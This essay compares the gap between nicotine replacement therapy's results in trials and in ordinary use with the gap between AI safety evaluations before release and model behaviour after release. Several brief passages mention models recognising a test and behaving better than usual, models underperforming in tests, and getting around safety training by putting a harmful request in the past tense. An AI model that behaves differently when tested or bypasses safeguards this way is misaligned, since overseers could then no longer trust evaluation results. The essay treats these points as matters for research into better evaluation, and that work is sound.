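# The efficacy-effectiveness gap in nicotine replacement trials as a model for AI safety evaluations

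## What a drug trial and an AI safety evaluation each measure

Nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) products, such as patches, gum and lozenges, supply nicotine without smoke to help people stop smoking. In randomised trials, smokers given NRT quit more often than smokers given a placebo. But many surveys of people who bought NRT for themselves have found little or no benefit. Medical researchers call this kind of difference an efficacy-effectiveness gap.

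Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question about what to expect from a model once people are using it. A developer might test a new model before release and find that it refuses nearly every request for help with a crime. Then millions of people start using the model with their own tools and for their own purposes. Smoking researchers have spent decades on their version of the question, and some of what they learned, though perhaps not all, may apply to AI.

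### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is a treatment's effect under the controlled conditions of a trial, and effectiveness is its effect in ordinary use. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, reduced the two terms to the questions "Can it work?" and "Does it work in practice?" Effectiveness can be higher or lower than efficacy, although in medicine people mostly worry about treatments that do worse outside the trial.

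Haynes credited the distinction to Archie Cochrane, a British epidemiologist. Cochrane gave a lecture called "Effectiveness and Efficiency" in Edinburgh on 20 March 1972, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Random reflections on the Cochrane half centenary* (2022), and published a book under the same title. He drew the distinction in different terms from those used today. Heather (2014) points out in *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* that Cochrane wrote "effectiveness" for what Brian Flay, in a 1986 paper with examples from smoking prevention, called efficacy, and "efficiency" for what Flay called effectiveness.

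In Flay's version, a treatment's effectiveness also depends on whether it is available to the people who need it and whether they accept it, which includes taking it properly. An efficacy trial keeps availability and acceptance as high as possible, but nobody does this for nicotine gum sold in pharmacies. A treatment can therefore have efficacy without effectiveness, but hardly the reverse. As Heather notes, a disappointing result from ordinary practice is also hard to interpret unless someone has already run an efficacy trial, because the treatment may be useless or people may simply not be taking it.

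In 1967, two French statisticians, Schwartz and Lellouch, drew a related distinction between "explanatory" trials, which test a precise causal hypothesis, and "pragmatic" trials, which help someone choose between real options. Their example, as summarised in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, was a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make them more sensitive to it. In an explanatory trial, the control patients also wait 30 days, perhaps on a placebo. In a pragmatic trial, they start radiotherapy at once, as they would without the drug. Both designs are sound, but they could lead to opposite conclusions if waiting is harmful.

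Most trials sit somewhere between the two poles, but in *Making trials matter*, Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) argue that far too many sit near the explanatory one. They partly blame regulators. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration warned that carelessness of any kind tends to hide differences between treatments, which gives a company hoping to show a difference good reason to run a tightly controlled trial. That reasoning works for a drug's benefits, but the incentive reverses in a search for harm, which is what most AI safety evaluations are. There the hoped-for result is to find nothing, and a careless search tends to produce that result.

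One trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) excluded people with recent cardiovascular events and followed patients for eight months on average. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular problems, but this was attributed to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The danger became undeniable only after a later trial with longer follow-up and some higher-risk patients, and the drug left the market. Treweek and Zwarenstein think far fewer people would have been exposed to the risk if the first trial had been less selective.

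### A nicotine trial and its arithmetic

Smokers who quit lose their supply of nicotine and suffer cravings and withdrawal symptoms. Nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) replaces some of that nicotine, which eases the change to not smoking at all, according to *Different doses, durations and modes of delivery of nicotine replacement therapy* (Theodoulou, Chepkin and colleagues, 2023). The main review of the trials, *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* (Hartmann-Boyce, Chepkin and colleagues, 2018), compares gum, patches, nasal spray, and inhaled and oral forms with a placebo or no NRT.

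In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly assign smokers to a real patch or an identical-looking one with no active dose. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else that affects quitting, such as how heavily people smoke and how badly they want to stop. Months later, the researchers count how many people in each group are abstinent. Stricter trials confirm abstinence with a chemical test instead of relying only on what smokers report. *Effectiveness of smoking cessation therapies* (Wu, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) included only trials that did this at one year.

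*Do Placebo Response Rates from Cessation Trials Inform on Strength of Addictions?* reports that in trials of six months or longer with 43,108 participants, roughly 17 of every 100 smokers on NRT were abstinent at the end, compared with roughly 10 of every 100 on placebo. There are three common ways to express the effect.

- The risk ratio divides one proportion by the other: 17% / 10% = 1.7. ("Risk" is the standard word even when the event is welcome.)
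- The odds ratio divides the odds. On NRT the odds of quitting are 17 to 83, or 0.205, and on placebo they are 10 to 90, or 0.111, so the odds ratio is about 1.84.
- The percentage-point difference subtracts: 17 − 10 = 7 points, or about one extra quitter for every 14 people treated.

For both ratios, 1 means no difference between the groups. (The published risk ratio is 1.6, with one extra quitter per 16 people; rounding and the method of pooling the trials probably explain the discrepancy.) The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and the gap between them grows as the event becomes more common. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that readers who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect, and that published reports often make this mistake. Comparing a trial's risk ratio with a survey's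 odds ratio therefore requires converting one of them first.

Of the 17 people in the example who quit on NRT, about 10 would have quit on placebo as well, so the success rate among users is a poor measure of the product's effect. The analysis normally counts smokers in the group they were assigned to, even if they threw the patches away after a week.

### What developers test before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's behaviour or abilities before its release. The developer usually runs it, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some models. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no standardised external audit of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

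Many of those frameworks tie test results to if-then commitments, under which the developer will add security measures, restrictions and monitoring if a model turns out to be able to give novices meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon. In Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues tabulated it, a "high" rating means the model is not released, and a "critical" rating means development stops. The tests have affected releases. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices such help. Developers commonly publish the results in a "system card", which also describes the model's training and limits.

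The word "evaluation" covers at least three different measurements here, and the comparison with drugs suits some of them better than others.

The AI safety evaluation most like a drug trial compares one model with and without a safeguard. The safeguard is the treatment, a prompt stands in for the patient, and the outcome is whether the model gives a harmful answer. If harmful answers fall from 10% of prompts to 1%, the risk ratio is 0.1. This design has an advantage over smoking trials because a tester can give the same prompt to both versions of the model. Smoking trials need random assignment because a smoker can't both wear the patch and go without it. Safety frameworks commonly call for something similar, testing the model's abilities before safeguards are added and assessing the remaining risk afterwards.

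A misbehaviour rate is the share of responses or conversations in which a model does a specified unwanted thing. It has no control group, so in the nicotine example it would be the 17% without the 10%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a recent method for estimating this rate, called deployment simulation. The developer takes the openings of real past conversations, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and audits the responses. The resulting rate is a forecast that the developer can compare with the rate in actual use after release. An effect such as NRT's is harder to check outside a trial, because doing so requires an estimate of how many users would have quit without it. Deployment simulation is most difficult for models that use tools, since a faithful replay may require the tester to rebuild files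 and other outside systems as they were.

Tests of dangerous ability are less like a trial of benefit. They measure what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it. Haynes argued that a treatment that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under usual ones. By the same logic, if experts cannot get a model to plan a working attack, ordinary users probably cannot either. That inference holds only if the test conditions were ideal, but models have underperformed in some experimental tests, and users may later have better tools than the testers had. A positive result shows that a system can complete a task, but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it gives little information about when the system will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its permissions will let the harm happen.

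Some ability tests are randomised trials. In an "uplift" study, researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and compare how well they do. This design looks much like that of the nicotine trial, although a large effect may be undesirable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials and notes that "uplift" has no agreed definition. The UK institute uses the word for help to bad actors, while the research organisation RAND includes any gain in human performance.

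### The "evaluation gap" in AI

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in pre-deployment tests and in the real world. They give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models, fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. For instance, a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, testers cannot think of every way in which a model might fail. For example, researchers have got around safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

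Bengio and colleagues cite two studies for the claim about prediction, and the second supports it more directly. In the first, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed about the same. These errors were found in an experiment, so a better-chosen test could have caught them before release. In the second, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting.

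Another cause is limited money and time. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) observes that organisations can test only a subset of the tasks a system will meet, and that real tasks tend to be more complex and varied than curated test tasks.

The evaluation gap is a broader concept than the efficacy-effectiveness gap, because a benchmark that measures the wrong thing would mislead even if real use were identical to the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it should, from external validity, which is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Nicotine trials have little trouble with construct validity because being off cigarettes after a year is very nearly the outcome everyone cares about, whereas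 "safe" is much harder to define.

### Six conditions for carrying a result over

If the test measures the right thing, its result should hold in ordinary use when six conditions are met. Most of them have precedents in the literature. Haynes says that effectiveness requires, besides efficacy, correct diagnosis, compliance by doctors, adherence by patients and access to care. A checklist in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes realistic conditions, no cherry-picking, and some control for models that recognise a test.

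1. The testers report all their results. If only the flattering trials or test runs see print, the published average is too good before anyone leaves the laboratory.
2. The sample covers the people or situations of real use. It often does not. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a community survey in which a median of 4% of people with current asthma would have qualified for the 17 major trials behind an international asthma guideline. For NRT, Cochrane, the review organisation named after the epidemiologist, says that its conclusions apply to smokers who are motivated to quit. For AI, the sample is a set of prompts or conversations.
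3. People use the product as the testers did. Patients typically take less than half of what doctors prescribe, by Haynes's account. A released model may run with tools and permissions that nobody tested.
4. The subject does not act differently because of the test. A smoker may guess that the patch is a dummy and lose heart; a model may recognise an evaluation and behave better than usual.
5. The outcome measure works equally well in both places. A trial can check a smoker's breath for carbon monoxide, whereas a survey mostly has to rely on memory. Similarly, a developer can grade every response in a test, but after release it may learn of a failure only if its monitoring or a user picks it up.
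6. Nothing important changes afterwards, in the product or in the world around it.

A gap between test results and real-world results can mean different things, depending on which of these conditions fails. If people use a product differently than they did in the test, its effect really does change. If testers leave out results, or a survey misses half the successes, the product's effect may be unchanged and only the evidence is wrong. Rewriting the test may not fix the problem, because the error may be in the real-world data.

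### The drug comparison as an argument

The comparison between medical AI and drugs came up often among 29 researchers at a workshop in Hanover in February 2025. Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, found it useful in arguing for rigorous validation and for surveillance after release, but warned that it "should not be extended uncritically". A drug typically has a stable chemical composition, whereas an AI system may change through updates or retraining, or because the clinic around it adapts, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed the test.

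Bürger and colleagues warn that instability makes a trial of AI harder to design and its result harder to interpret, but they do not hold that such trials are impossible. Pharmacologists can establish that a drug works without knowing how, and the same is true of software. The warning comes from a workshop on healthcare tools, where the usual question is whether patients benefit, and it mostly concerns the condition that nothing important changes afterwards. It leaves open whether problems such as selective reporting or unrepresentative samples work the same way in both fields.

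The argument from nicotine to AI has several steps. NRT helped smokers in trials but seemed to help much less outside them. Identifiable failures of the six conditions explain the loss. The same failures occur when developers test AI models, so good safety results should weaken after release too. Each step could be wrong. If the surveys were wrong about NRT, the lesson for AI would concern poor follow-up data more than poor tests. A failure that matters a great deal for smokers may be trivial for software, or the other way round. AI tests can also exaggerate danger, as when a model shows an ability under expert pressure that no user ever draws out. In that case, the model is safer in use than its test results indicate.

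## The benefit of nicotine replacement inside and outside trials

Extensive evidence shows that NRT works in trials. The evidence that it does much less for people who buy it in a shop varies considerably between studies.

### The placebo-controlled trials

*Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* pools 133 studies with 64,640 participants, who typically smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day when they enrolled. Across all forms of NRT, participants who received it were 1.55 times as likely as those in control groups to be abstinent after at least six months (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 1.61).

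| Product | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum | 56 | 22,581 | 1.49 (1.40 to 1.60) |
| Patch | 51 | 25,754 | 1.64 (1.53 to 1.75) |
| Tablets and lozenges | 8 | 4,439 | 1.52 (1.32 to 1.74) |
| Inhalator | 4 | 976 | 1.90 (1.36 to 2.67) |
| Nasal spray | 4 | 887 | 2.02 (1.49 to 2.73) |

The inhalator and the spray look best, but each figure comes from only four trials, and both intervals are wide enough to include the patch's result.

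The reviewers rated this evidence as high quality, even though they judged most of the studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias. When they repeated the analysis with only the low-risk studies, the result did not change significantly.

They also found that the relative benefit was similar across settings and levels of support. Counselling helped people quit, but it helped the control groups too. Suppose counselling raises the quit rate on placebo from 6% to 10%. With a risk ratio of 1.55, the quit rate on NRT then rises from 9.3% to 15.5%. If the same holds for people who buy patches in a shop, fewer of them should quit without counselling, but NRT should still multiply their chances of quitting by about the same factor.

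The 2018 review added 18 studies to the 2012 version and concluded that further research was very unlikely to change the estimate. Cochrane's later reviews mostly address other questions. Theodoulou and colleagues compared types and doses of NRT with one another, in 68 studies with 43,327 people, and left the comparison with placebo to a separate review. Lindson, Theodoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, compared drugs and e-cigarettes in a network meta-analysis, which can rank treatments that nobody has tested head to head. The August 2026 e-cigarette review, summarised in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026), found about four more quitters per 100 people with nicotine e-cigarettes than with NRT. So NRT may no longer be the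 best way to take nicotine without smoke, but that does not affect whether it beats a placebo.

### Trials that imitated a shop

The 1.55 may not apply to someone who buys patches at a pharmacy, so some researchers ran trials under conditions meant to resemble over-the-counter sale. In 2003, Hughes and colleagues pooled four such randomised trials, which compared nicotine patches with placebo patches. The odds ratios ranged from 2.1 to 3.2, and the pooled odds ratio of 2.5 (95% interval 1.8 to 3.6) was no smaller than the effect in other trials.

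Hughes and colleagues also looked at four studies, two of them randomised, that compared over-the-counter NRT with prescription NRT. The odds ratios ranged from 0.3 to 3.6. The pooled value was 1.4, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.3, which gives little indication of which way of supplying NRT is better. Long-term quit rates with over-the-counter NRT were low, at about 7% overall and only 1% in one study. A low quit rate is compatible with a large odds ratio, because a small chance of quitting can double and still be small.

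Walsh (2008), in *Over-the-counter nicotine replacement therapy*, thought that these trials bore little resemblance to buying NRT in a shop. Walsh reviewed 12 studies, including the four with placebo. The participants smoked 25 cigarettes a day on average. Unlike shop customers, they received NRT free and had an average of 7.6 personal contacts with study staff. Most of the studies did not actively follow up everyone who had enrolled, and Walsh also criticised the lack of checks on whether participants had guessed which patch they were wearing. Walsh concluded that nobody had convincingly shown over-the-counter NRT to be better than quitting unaided.

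Some of these objections are more damaging than others. In a placebo trial, both groups get free patches and the same visits, so these can't by themselves explain why the nicotine group did better. They would matter if nicotine worked only or mainly in people who had that contact, but the Cochrane result on support makes this doubtful. The failure to check whether smokers had guessed their treatment is harder to dismiss, because those who know they have the real patch may try harder. Walsh also has a fair complaint that, by 2008, no good trial had tested NRT the way most buyers use it.

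### Three surveys in California

The best-known evidence against NRT in ordinary use came from telephone surveys. *Impact of Over-the-Counter Sales on Effectiveness of Pharmaceutical Aids for Smoking Cessation* (Pierce and Gilpin, JAMA, 2002) used the California Tobacco Surveys of 1992, 1996 and 1999. These included 5,247, 9,725 and 6,412 people, respectively, who had smoked in the previous year, and 68% to 73% of the adults selected for interview took part. Interviewers asked respondents how long their most recent quit attempt of at least a day had lasted and whether they had used any aid.

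The timing of the surveys was useful because they spanned NRT's move from prescription to over-the-counter sale. In 1992 Californians could get NRT only on prescription. By mid-August 1996 it was widely available over the counter. The 1996 survey ran from September to December and asked about the whole previous year, so it covered both prescription and over-the-counter use. In 1999, according to Pierce and Gilpin, all NRT was sold over the counter. The estimated number of Californians who used NRT in a year rose from about 116,000 in 1992 to 423,000 in 1999.

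People who choose NRT tend to be heavier smokers, who find it harder to quit. To account for this, Pierce and Gilpin analysed people who had smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day separately from lighter smokers. Within each group, they compared how quickly NRT users and non-users went back to smoking, adjusting for age, sex, race or ethnicity, education, and the number of cigarettes smoked a day one year earlier. They counted anyone still abstinent at the interview as abstinent up to that day, and made no assumption about whether that person relapsed later.

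Among the moderate to heavy smokers, NRT users stayed off cigarettes longer than non-users in all three surveys, a statistically significant difference each time. The advantage lasted in 1992 and 1996, but in 1999 it was gone after about three months, when the curves for the two groups became nearly identical. NRT still seemed to help people through the early weeks, but many of them went back to smoking later.

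Two features of the data make this result hard to dismiss. The same kind of survey, in the same state and with the same adjustments, found a lasting benefit in 1992, so the method could detect one. The curves for people who quit without any drug were also almost the same in all three years, so the advantage did not disappear because unaided quitting had become easier.

However, the people using NRT may have changed along with the way it was sold. Among quitters who had smoked 20 to 24 cigarettes a day, the share using a drug rose from 11% in 1992 to 32% in 1999 (the later figure includes antidepressants). The model could adjust for how much those new users smoked, but not for how determined they were or what led them to use a patch. The claim about long-term benefit also rests on a visual reading of where the curves meet, as Pierce and Gilpin report a significance test for the attempt as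 a whole but none for the later months alone. The average length of use was about four weeks in every survey, which is evidence against the idea that shop customers stopped using the product sooner, and Pierce and Gilpin concluded that short use could not be the whole explanation.

The survey showed no advantage from drugs at any point for light smokers, who made up nearly 60% of California's smokers by 1999. Cochrane notes that there is little trial evidence for people who smoke fewer than 10 to 15 cigarettes a day, so trials had not established a benefit for them that could be lost in ordinary use. Light smokers accounted for more than a third of the increase in Californians using a drug to quit from 1996 to 1999. A combined figure for all users would look worse than the trial results partly because the drugs had reached people whom the trials hardly covered.

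### Later surveys with different designs

Harvard Gazette's *Nicotine letdown* describes a study by Hillel Alpert and two colleagues in Boston. They interviewed 787 people in Massachusetts who had recently quit smoking, in three periods between 2001 and 2006, and asked what help they had used. By each following interview, between a quarter and a third of the recent quitters were smoking again. People who had used NRT for more than six weeks relapsed about as often as those who had not, with or without professional counselling. Heavily dependent smokers who had used NRT without counselling did worst, with odds of relapse 2.68 times as high. Alpert concluded that NRT was no better for quitting in the long term than trying to quit alone.

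The design cannot support that conclusion, because a study that begins with successful quitters cannot show whether NRT helped them quit. In the trial figures given earlier, 17 of every 100 smokers quit on NRT and 10 of every 100 on placebo. If 30% of the quitters in each group then relapse, about 12 and 7 are left, so NRT has still produced 1.7 times as many lasting quitters despite equal relapse rates. The manufacturers Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline were right to make this point, which the trade magazine MM+M reported at the time, though they had an obvious interest in it. Participation was also a weakness, with rates of 46%, 56% and 68% in the three rounds, according to *Nicotine replacement therapy*, George's (2012) letter to an Australian medical journal. Alpert's data do suggest that having used NRT gives no extra protection against relapse once a person has stopped smoking, which is a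 narrower finding and roughly in line with the late relapses in California.

Leas and colleagues (2018) used a better design for this question in *Effectiveness of Pharmaceutical Smoking Cessation Aids in a Nationally Representative Cohort*. They took data from two national US surveys, from 2002–2003 and 2010–2011, that each interviewed the same people twice, a year apart. They analyzed 2,129 people who smoked at the first interview and tried to quit before the second. They estimated how likely each person was to use a drug to quit from 12 characteristics, including nicotine dependence, past attempts, confidence about quitting and whether the home was smoke-free. They then matched users with non-users who had been about equally likely to use one. This matching aims to make the two groups similar, as random assignment does in a trial.

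In the matched groups, NRT users were one percentage point more likely to have been abstinent for at least 30 days at the second interview, with a 95% interval from 3 points less likely to 6 points more likely. Two prescription drugs, varenicline and bupropion, did no better. Leas and colleagues concluded that confounding had not produced the poor results of earlier surveys, and suggested that the trials had worked partly because they came with counselling. Fewer than 2% of the people using a drug had any, according to UC San Diego's *Study: Medications Alone Don't Help Smokers Quit*. (John Pierce, of the California paper, was the senior author here as well, so these are not entirely independent voices.)

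The survey's interval is wide enough to include both no benefit and, just barely, the full benefit found in trials. If 10% of smokers quit without help, the Cochrane risk ratio of 1.55 predicts a gain of 5.5 percentage points, which is inside the interval. The survey's point estimate is close to zero, which is some evidence that the benefit is smaller outside trials, but it cannot establish that the benefit disappeared.

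### Randomised trials in ordinary services

Matching can balance only the characteristics that interviewers asked about. To remove self-selection altogether, researchers have to randomly assign who gets NRT and then let people choose whether to use it. Two trials of this kind had opposite results.

In England, Ferguson, Docherty and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of offering different levels of support and free nicotine replacement therapy*, recruited 2,591 callers to the National Health Service (NHS) smoking helpline. All had agreed to set a date for quitting. Everyone got the standard service, which included motivational messages, an offer of a few phone calls, and information on how to obtain NRT and other help from the NHS. Half of them, chosen at random, also got an offer of free patches, three weeks' supply at first and another three on request. (The trial tested extra counselling at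 the same time, and that made no difference either.)

After one month, 520 people in each group were abstinent. After six months, 17.7% of those offered patches said they had stopped smoking, compared with 20.1% of those not offered them (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.70 to 1.04). Carbon monoxide breath tests confirmed abstinence in 6.6% of those offered patches and 9.4% of those not offered them, a larger and statistically significant difference.

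It seems unlikely that free patches did harm, though that is what this result means if taken literally. Researchers got a breath sample from only about half of those who said they had quit, and from fewer in the group offered patches (47% against 56%), so untested quitters account for part of the difference in quit rates. They also reached only 52% of participants by phone at six months, and counted those who gave no answer as smokers.

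A better explanation for the lack of benefit is that the group without the offer also used a lot of NRT. Of the 684 people in that group whom the researchers reached by phone at six months, 222 had obtained NRT without a prescription and 254 from a health professional. Depending on how many did both, between 37% and 70% had obtained NRT. In the group with the offer, 500 of the 670 people reached had used at least some of the free patches. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding one more way to get NRT in a country where it was already easy to get, rather than the effect of NRT compared with no NRT.

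Ferguson and colleagues suggested something similar, and some of the team later tested it. Docherty, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Does use of ‘non-trial’ cessation support help explain the lack of effect*, adjusted the result for all the help that participants had found elsewhere. The odds ratio changed only from 0.86 to 0.84, and they concluded that outside help did not explain the result. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out. People look for outside help after the trial has started, some of them because their attempt to quit is going badly, and adjusting for such a choice can introduce bias.

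The two groups in the Canadian trial differed much more sharply. In *Effect of Mailing Nicotine Patches on Tobacco Cessation Among Adult Smokers*, Cunningham, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) phoned random households and interviewed 2,093 people who smoked at least 10 cigarettes a day. Among many other questions, the interviewers asked whether they would be interested in free nicotine patches if the health ministry offered them. The researchers randomised 1,000 people who said yes, would use the patches within a week, and had no medical reason to avoid them. Half were mailed a five-week supply with written instructions but no counselling. The other half heard nothing more about patches, and nobody in either group knew that there was a trial.

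Six months later, 38 of the 500 people who had been sent patches (7.6%) reported not smoking for the past 30 days, compared with 15 of 499 in the control group (3.0%; odds ratio 2.65, interval 1.44 to 4.89). The patch group did better even though, of the 427 members who answered at eight weeks, 246 had used any patches and only 46 had used them all. In the control group, only 30 of 436 had bought patches by then, so the two groups still differed in how much NRT they used.

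The trial's main weakness is in confirming who had quit. The researchers asked participants to post back saliva samples, but got usable ones from only about half of those who said they had quit, partly because some samples had evaporated. There were 14 confirmed quitters against 5. The odds ratio was about the same, at 2.85, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 7.96, and a couple of quitters more or fewer could have changed whether the result was statistically significant. The trial also had no placebo. Receiving patches in the post may itself prompt people to try to quit, and the trial cannot separate that from the effect of the nicotine.

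A repeat trial supports the result. An analysis of the first trial had suggested a very large effect in rural areas, with an odds ratio of 9.59. Cunningham, Chaiton and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Postal-Mailed Nicotine Patches on Tobacco Cessation Among Smokers*, therefore ran the trial again with 498 smokers recruited from rural Canada. The odds ratio was 3.29, well below 9.59 but close to the original trial's overall result. This time, the researchers did not use any chemical test to confirm that participants had quit.

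An older American trial is closer to the English trial in design, but its result is closer to those of the Canadian trials. It randomised 4,614 people who called Oregon's quitline, at a time when free help was much scarcer than in England. Among callers who got one brief counselling call, 17% of those offered free patches were abstinent after a year, compared with 12% of those not offered them. The odds ratio across all levels of counselling was 1.58. It dropped to 1.30, still statistically significant, when the researchers estimated the missing outcomes instead of counting everyone they could not reach as a smoker.

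| Trial | Quit without the offer | Quit with the offer | Risk ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon quitline, one brief call (12 months) | 12% | 17% | 1.4 | +5 |
| English quitline (6 months) | 20.1% | 17.7% | 0.9 | −2 |
| Canada, patches by post (6 months) | 3.0% | 7.6% | 2.5 | +5 |
| Rural Canada, patches by post (6 months) | 3.7% | 11.1% | 3.0 | +7 |

All of these figures are self-reported. The Canadian risk ratios are higher than any in the Cochrane table, mostly because so few people in the control groups quit. These smokers had not asked for help, and when only 3% of a control group quits, even a modest gain produces a large ratio. The gains in the first Canadian trial and the Oregon trial are about equal in percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their gain as smaller than the one in clinical trials of the patch.

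### What is agreed and what is disputed

Nobody in this literature seriously disputes that NRT raises quit rates in placebo-controlled trials, at least for people who smoke 15 or more cigarettes a day and want to stop, and few dispute that most people who use it on their own go back to smoking. Even Pierce and Gilpin, who did as much as anyone to cast doubt on over-the-counter NRT, found that it helped heavier smokers in the first weeks.

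Researchers disagree about how much lasting benefit NRT has outside trials, with estimates ranging from none to roughly what the trials found. Those who think the benefit disappears cite the California survey of 1999 and the matched national samples, and they usually explain the loss by saying that buyers go without counselling. That explanation doesn't fit well with the Canadian trials, in which patches sent with only a letter more than doubled the quit rate. Those who think the benefit lasts can answer that surveys are misleading, because smokers who find it harder to quit choose NRT and because smokers forget failed attempts. But their evidence comes from a few trials with little chemical confirmation of quitting and no placebo, and GlaxoSmithKline, which sells patches, supplied the ones used in Oregon.

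On balance, the randomised evidence deserves more weight, and it suggests that the effect shrinks in some circumstances but does not disappear. The main exception is the English result, where the control group could easily get NRT. If this reading is right, the gap between trials and ordinary use is real for the number of people who quit, but much less certain for the product's relative effect. A developer who cites nicotine replacement as proof that good test results disappear after release is relying on the gap in relative effect.

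## How real-world data can exaggerate or hide a gap

Surveys of NRT in ordinary use could make it look ineffective even if it helps, because smokers choose for themselves whether to use it and some forget their failed attempts to quit. Developers can make similar errors when they measure an AI model's behaviour after release.

### Who chooses nicotine replacement

Confounding by indication is bias that occurs when people who choose a treatment already differ from those who don't in their chance of success. Someone who smokes within minutes of waking has more reason to buy patches than someone who smokes only at parties, and is also more likely to fail to quit. In a simple comparison of patch users with non-users, the effect of addiction would look like an effect of the patches.

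*Prevalence of Popular Smoking Cessation Aids in England* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this bias can be. It uses data from the Smoking Toolkit Study, a monthly household survey, on 25,094 people interviewed between November 2006 and June 2024 who had smoked in the past year and made at least one serious attempt to stop. About a quarter had bought NRT over the counter for their latest attempt, and 7% had got it on prescription. Of those who had bought it over the counter, 13.5% were still not smoking at the interview, compared with 18.0% of those who had used no aid.

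The researchers then fitted three regression models to estimate an odds ratio for each aid while holding other variables constant. Model 1 adjusts only for the other aids a person used, so that the effect of an e-cigarette, for example, is not attributed to gum. Model 2 does not adjust for other aids, but does adjust for characteristics of the person and the quit attempt: age, gender, socioeconomic position, strength of urges to smoke, when the attempt began, the number of earlier attempts that year, whether the attempt was planned, and whether the person cut down first or stopped abruptly. It also adjusts for the date and whether the interview was by phone. Model 3 adjusts for all of the variables in Models 1 and 2.

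| Aid | Raw quit rate | Model 1: other aids | Model 2: person and attempt | Model 3: both (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter NRT | 13.5% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15) |
| Prescription NRT | 15.0% | 0.82 | 1.33 | 1.33 (1.12 to 1.58) |
| Varenicline | 19.7% | 1.16 | 1.67 | 1.80 (1.50 to 2.18) |
| E-cigarettes | 23.9% | 1.51 | 1.90 | 1.95 (1.74 to 2.17) |

In model 1, people who bought NRT had 30% lower odds of success than people who did not. Adding the personal factors raises the odds ratio from 0.70 to 1.03, so nearly all of the apparent harm came from differences between the people. Leaving the other aids out of the adjustment lowers the odds ratio only to 0.96, probably because the comparison group then includes many e-cigarette users, who did well.

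The adjustment reverses the result for prescription NRT, from apparent harm to a benefit. It also reverses the result for people who used no help. Their raw quit rate was slightly above the overall average of 17.7%, but after adjustment their odds of success were about a third lower than those of people who used some kind of help.

Over-the-counter NRT still shows no measurable benefit, and the sample is too large for chance to explain this. Jackson and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first was that buying NRT makes no difference, and the second was that it helps, with roughly two-thirds of the plausible odds ratios lying between 1 and 1.5. The Bayes factor of 0.22 means the data were about four and a half times as likely if NRT made no difference as if it helped. The confidence interval also excludes the Cochrane estimate.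 If 18% of people quit unaided, Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.55 is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.76, far above the interval's upper limit of 1.15.

However, neither calculation can be used to detect bias, because both depend on the adjusted comparison being fair. If it is unfair, comparing 25,000 people produces a very precise but wrong estimate.

### What the adjustment could miss

Jackson and colleagues suggest that NRT did better on prescription because people who buy it themselves use too little or use it incorrectly. But someone who makes an appointment with a doctor may also be more determined to quit than someone who picks up a packet of gum while shopping. None of the models adjusted for determination, so either explanation could account for the difference between 1.33 and 1.03.

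*Characteristics of selectors of nicotine replacement therapy*, by Shiffman, Di Marino and Sweeney, provides direct evidence that the usual measures of addiction miss some differences between NRT users and other smokers. The researchers surveyed 9,630 American smokers by post. Those who had used NRT smoked more, scored higher on tests of dependence, and had suffered more craving and withdrawal when they tried to stop. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for how much people smoked and how soon after waking they had their first cigarette, and they appeared even among light smokers. This weakens the California surveys, since Pierce and Gilpin relied on daily cigarette counts to make users and non-users comparable. However, GlaxoSmithKline paid for the study, and all three researchers were consultants to the company. The survey also covered only current smokers, so it left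 out everyone who had used NRT and quit for good, which may exaggerate how dependent NRT users are.

The English survey has a more specific problem, because it measured urges to smoke at the interview, after the attempt to quit. People who have stopped successfully tend to have weaker urges, and 39% of those who had quit with NRT were still using it, which would weaken their urges further. A model that uses weak urges as a sign that quitting was easy may therefore attribute some of NRT's effect to the person.

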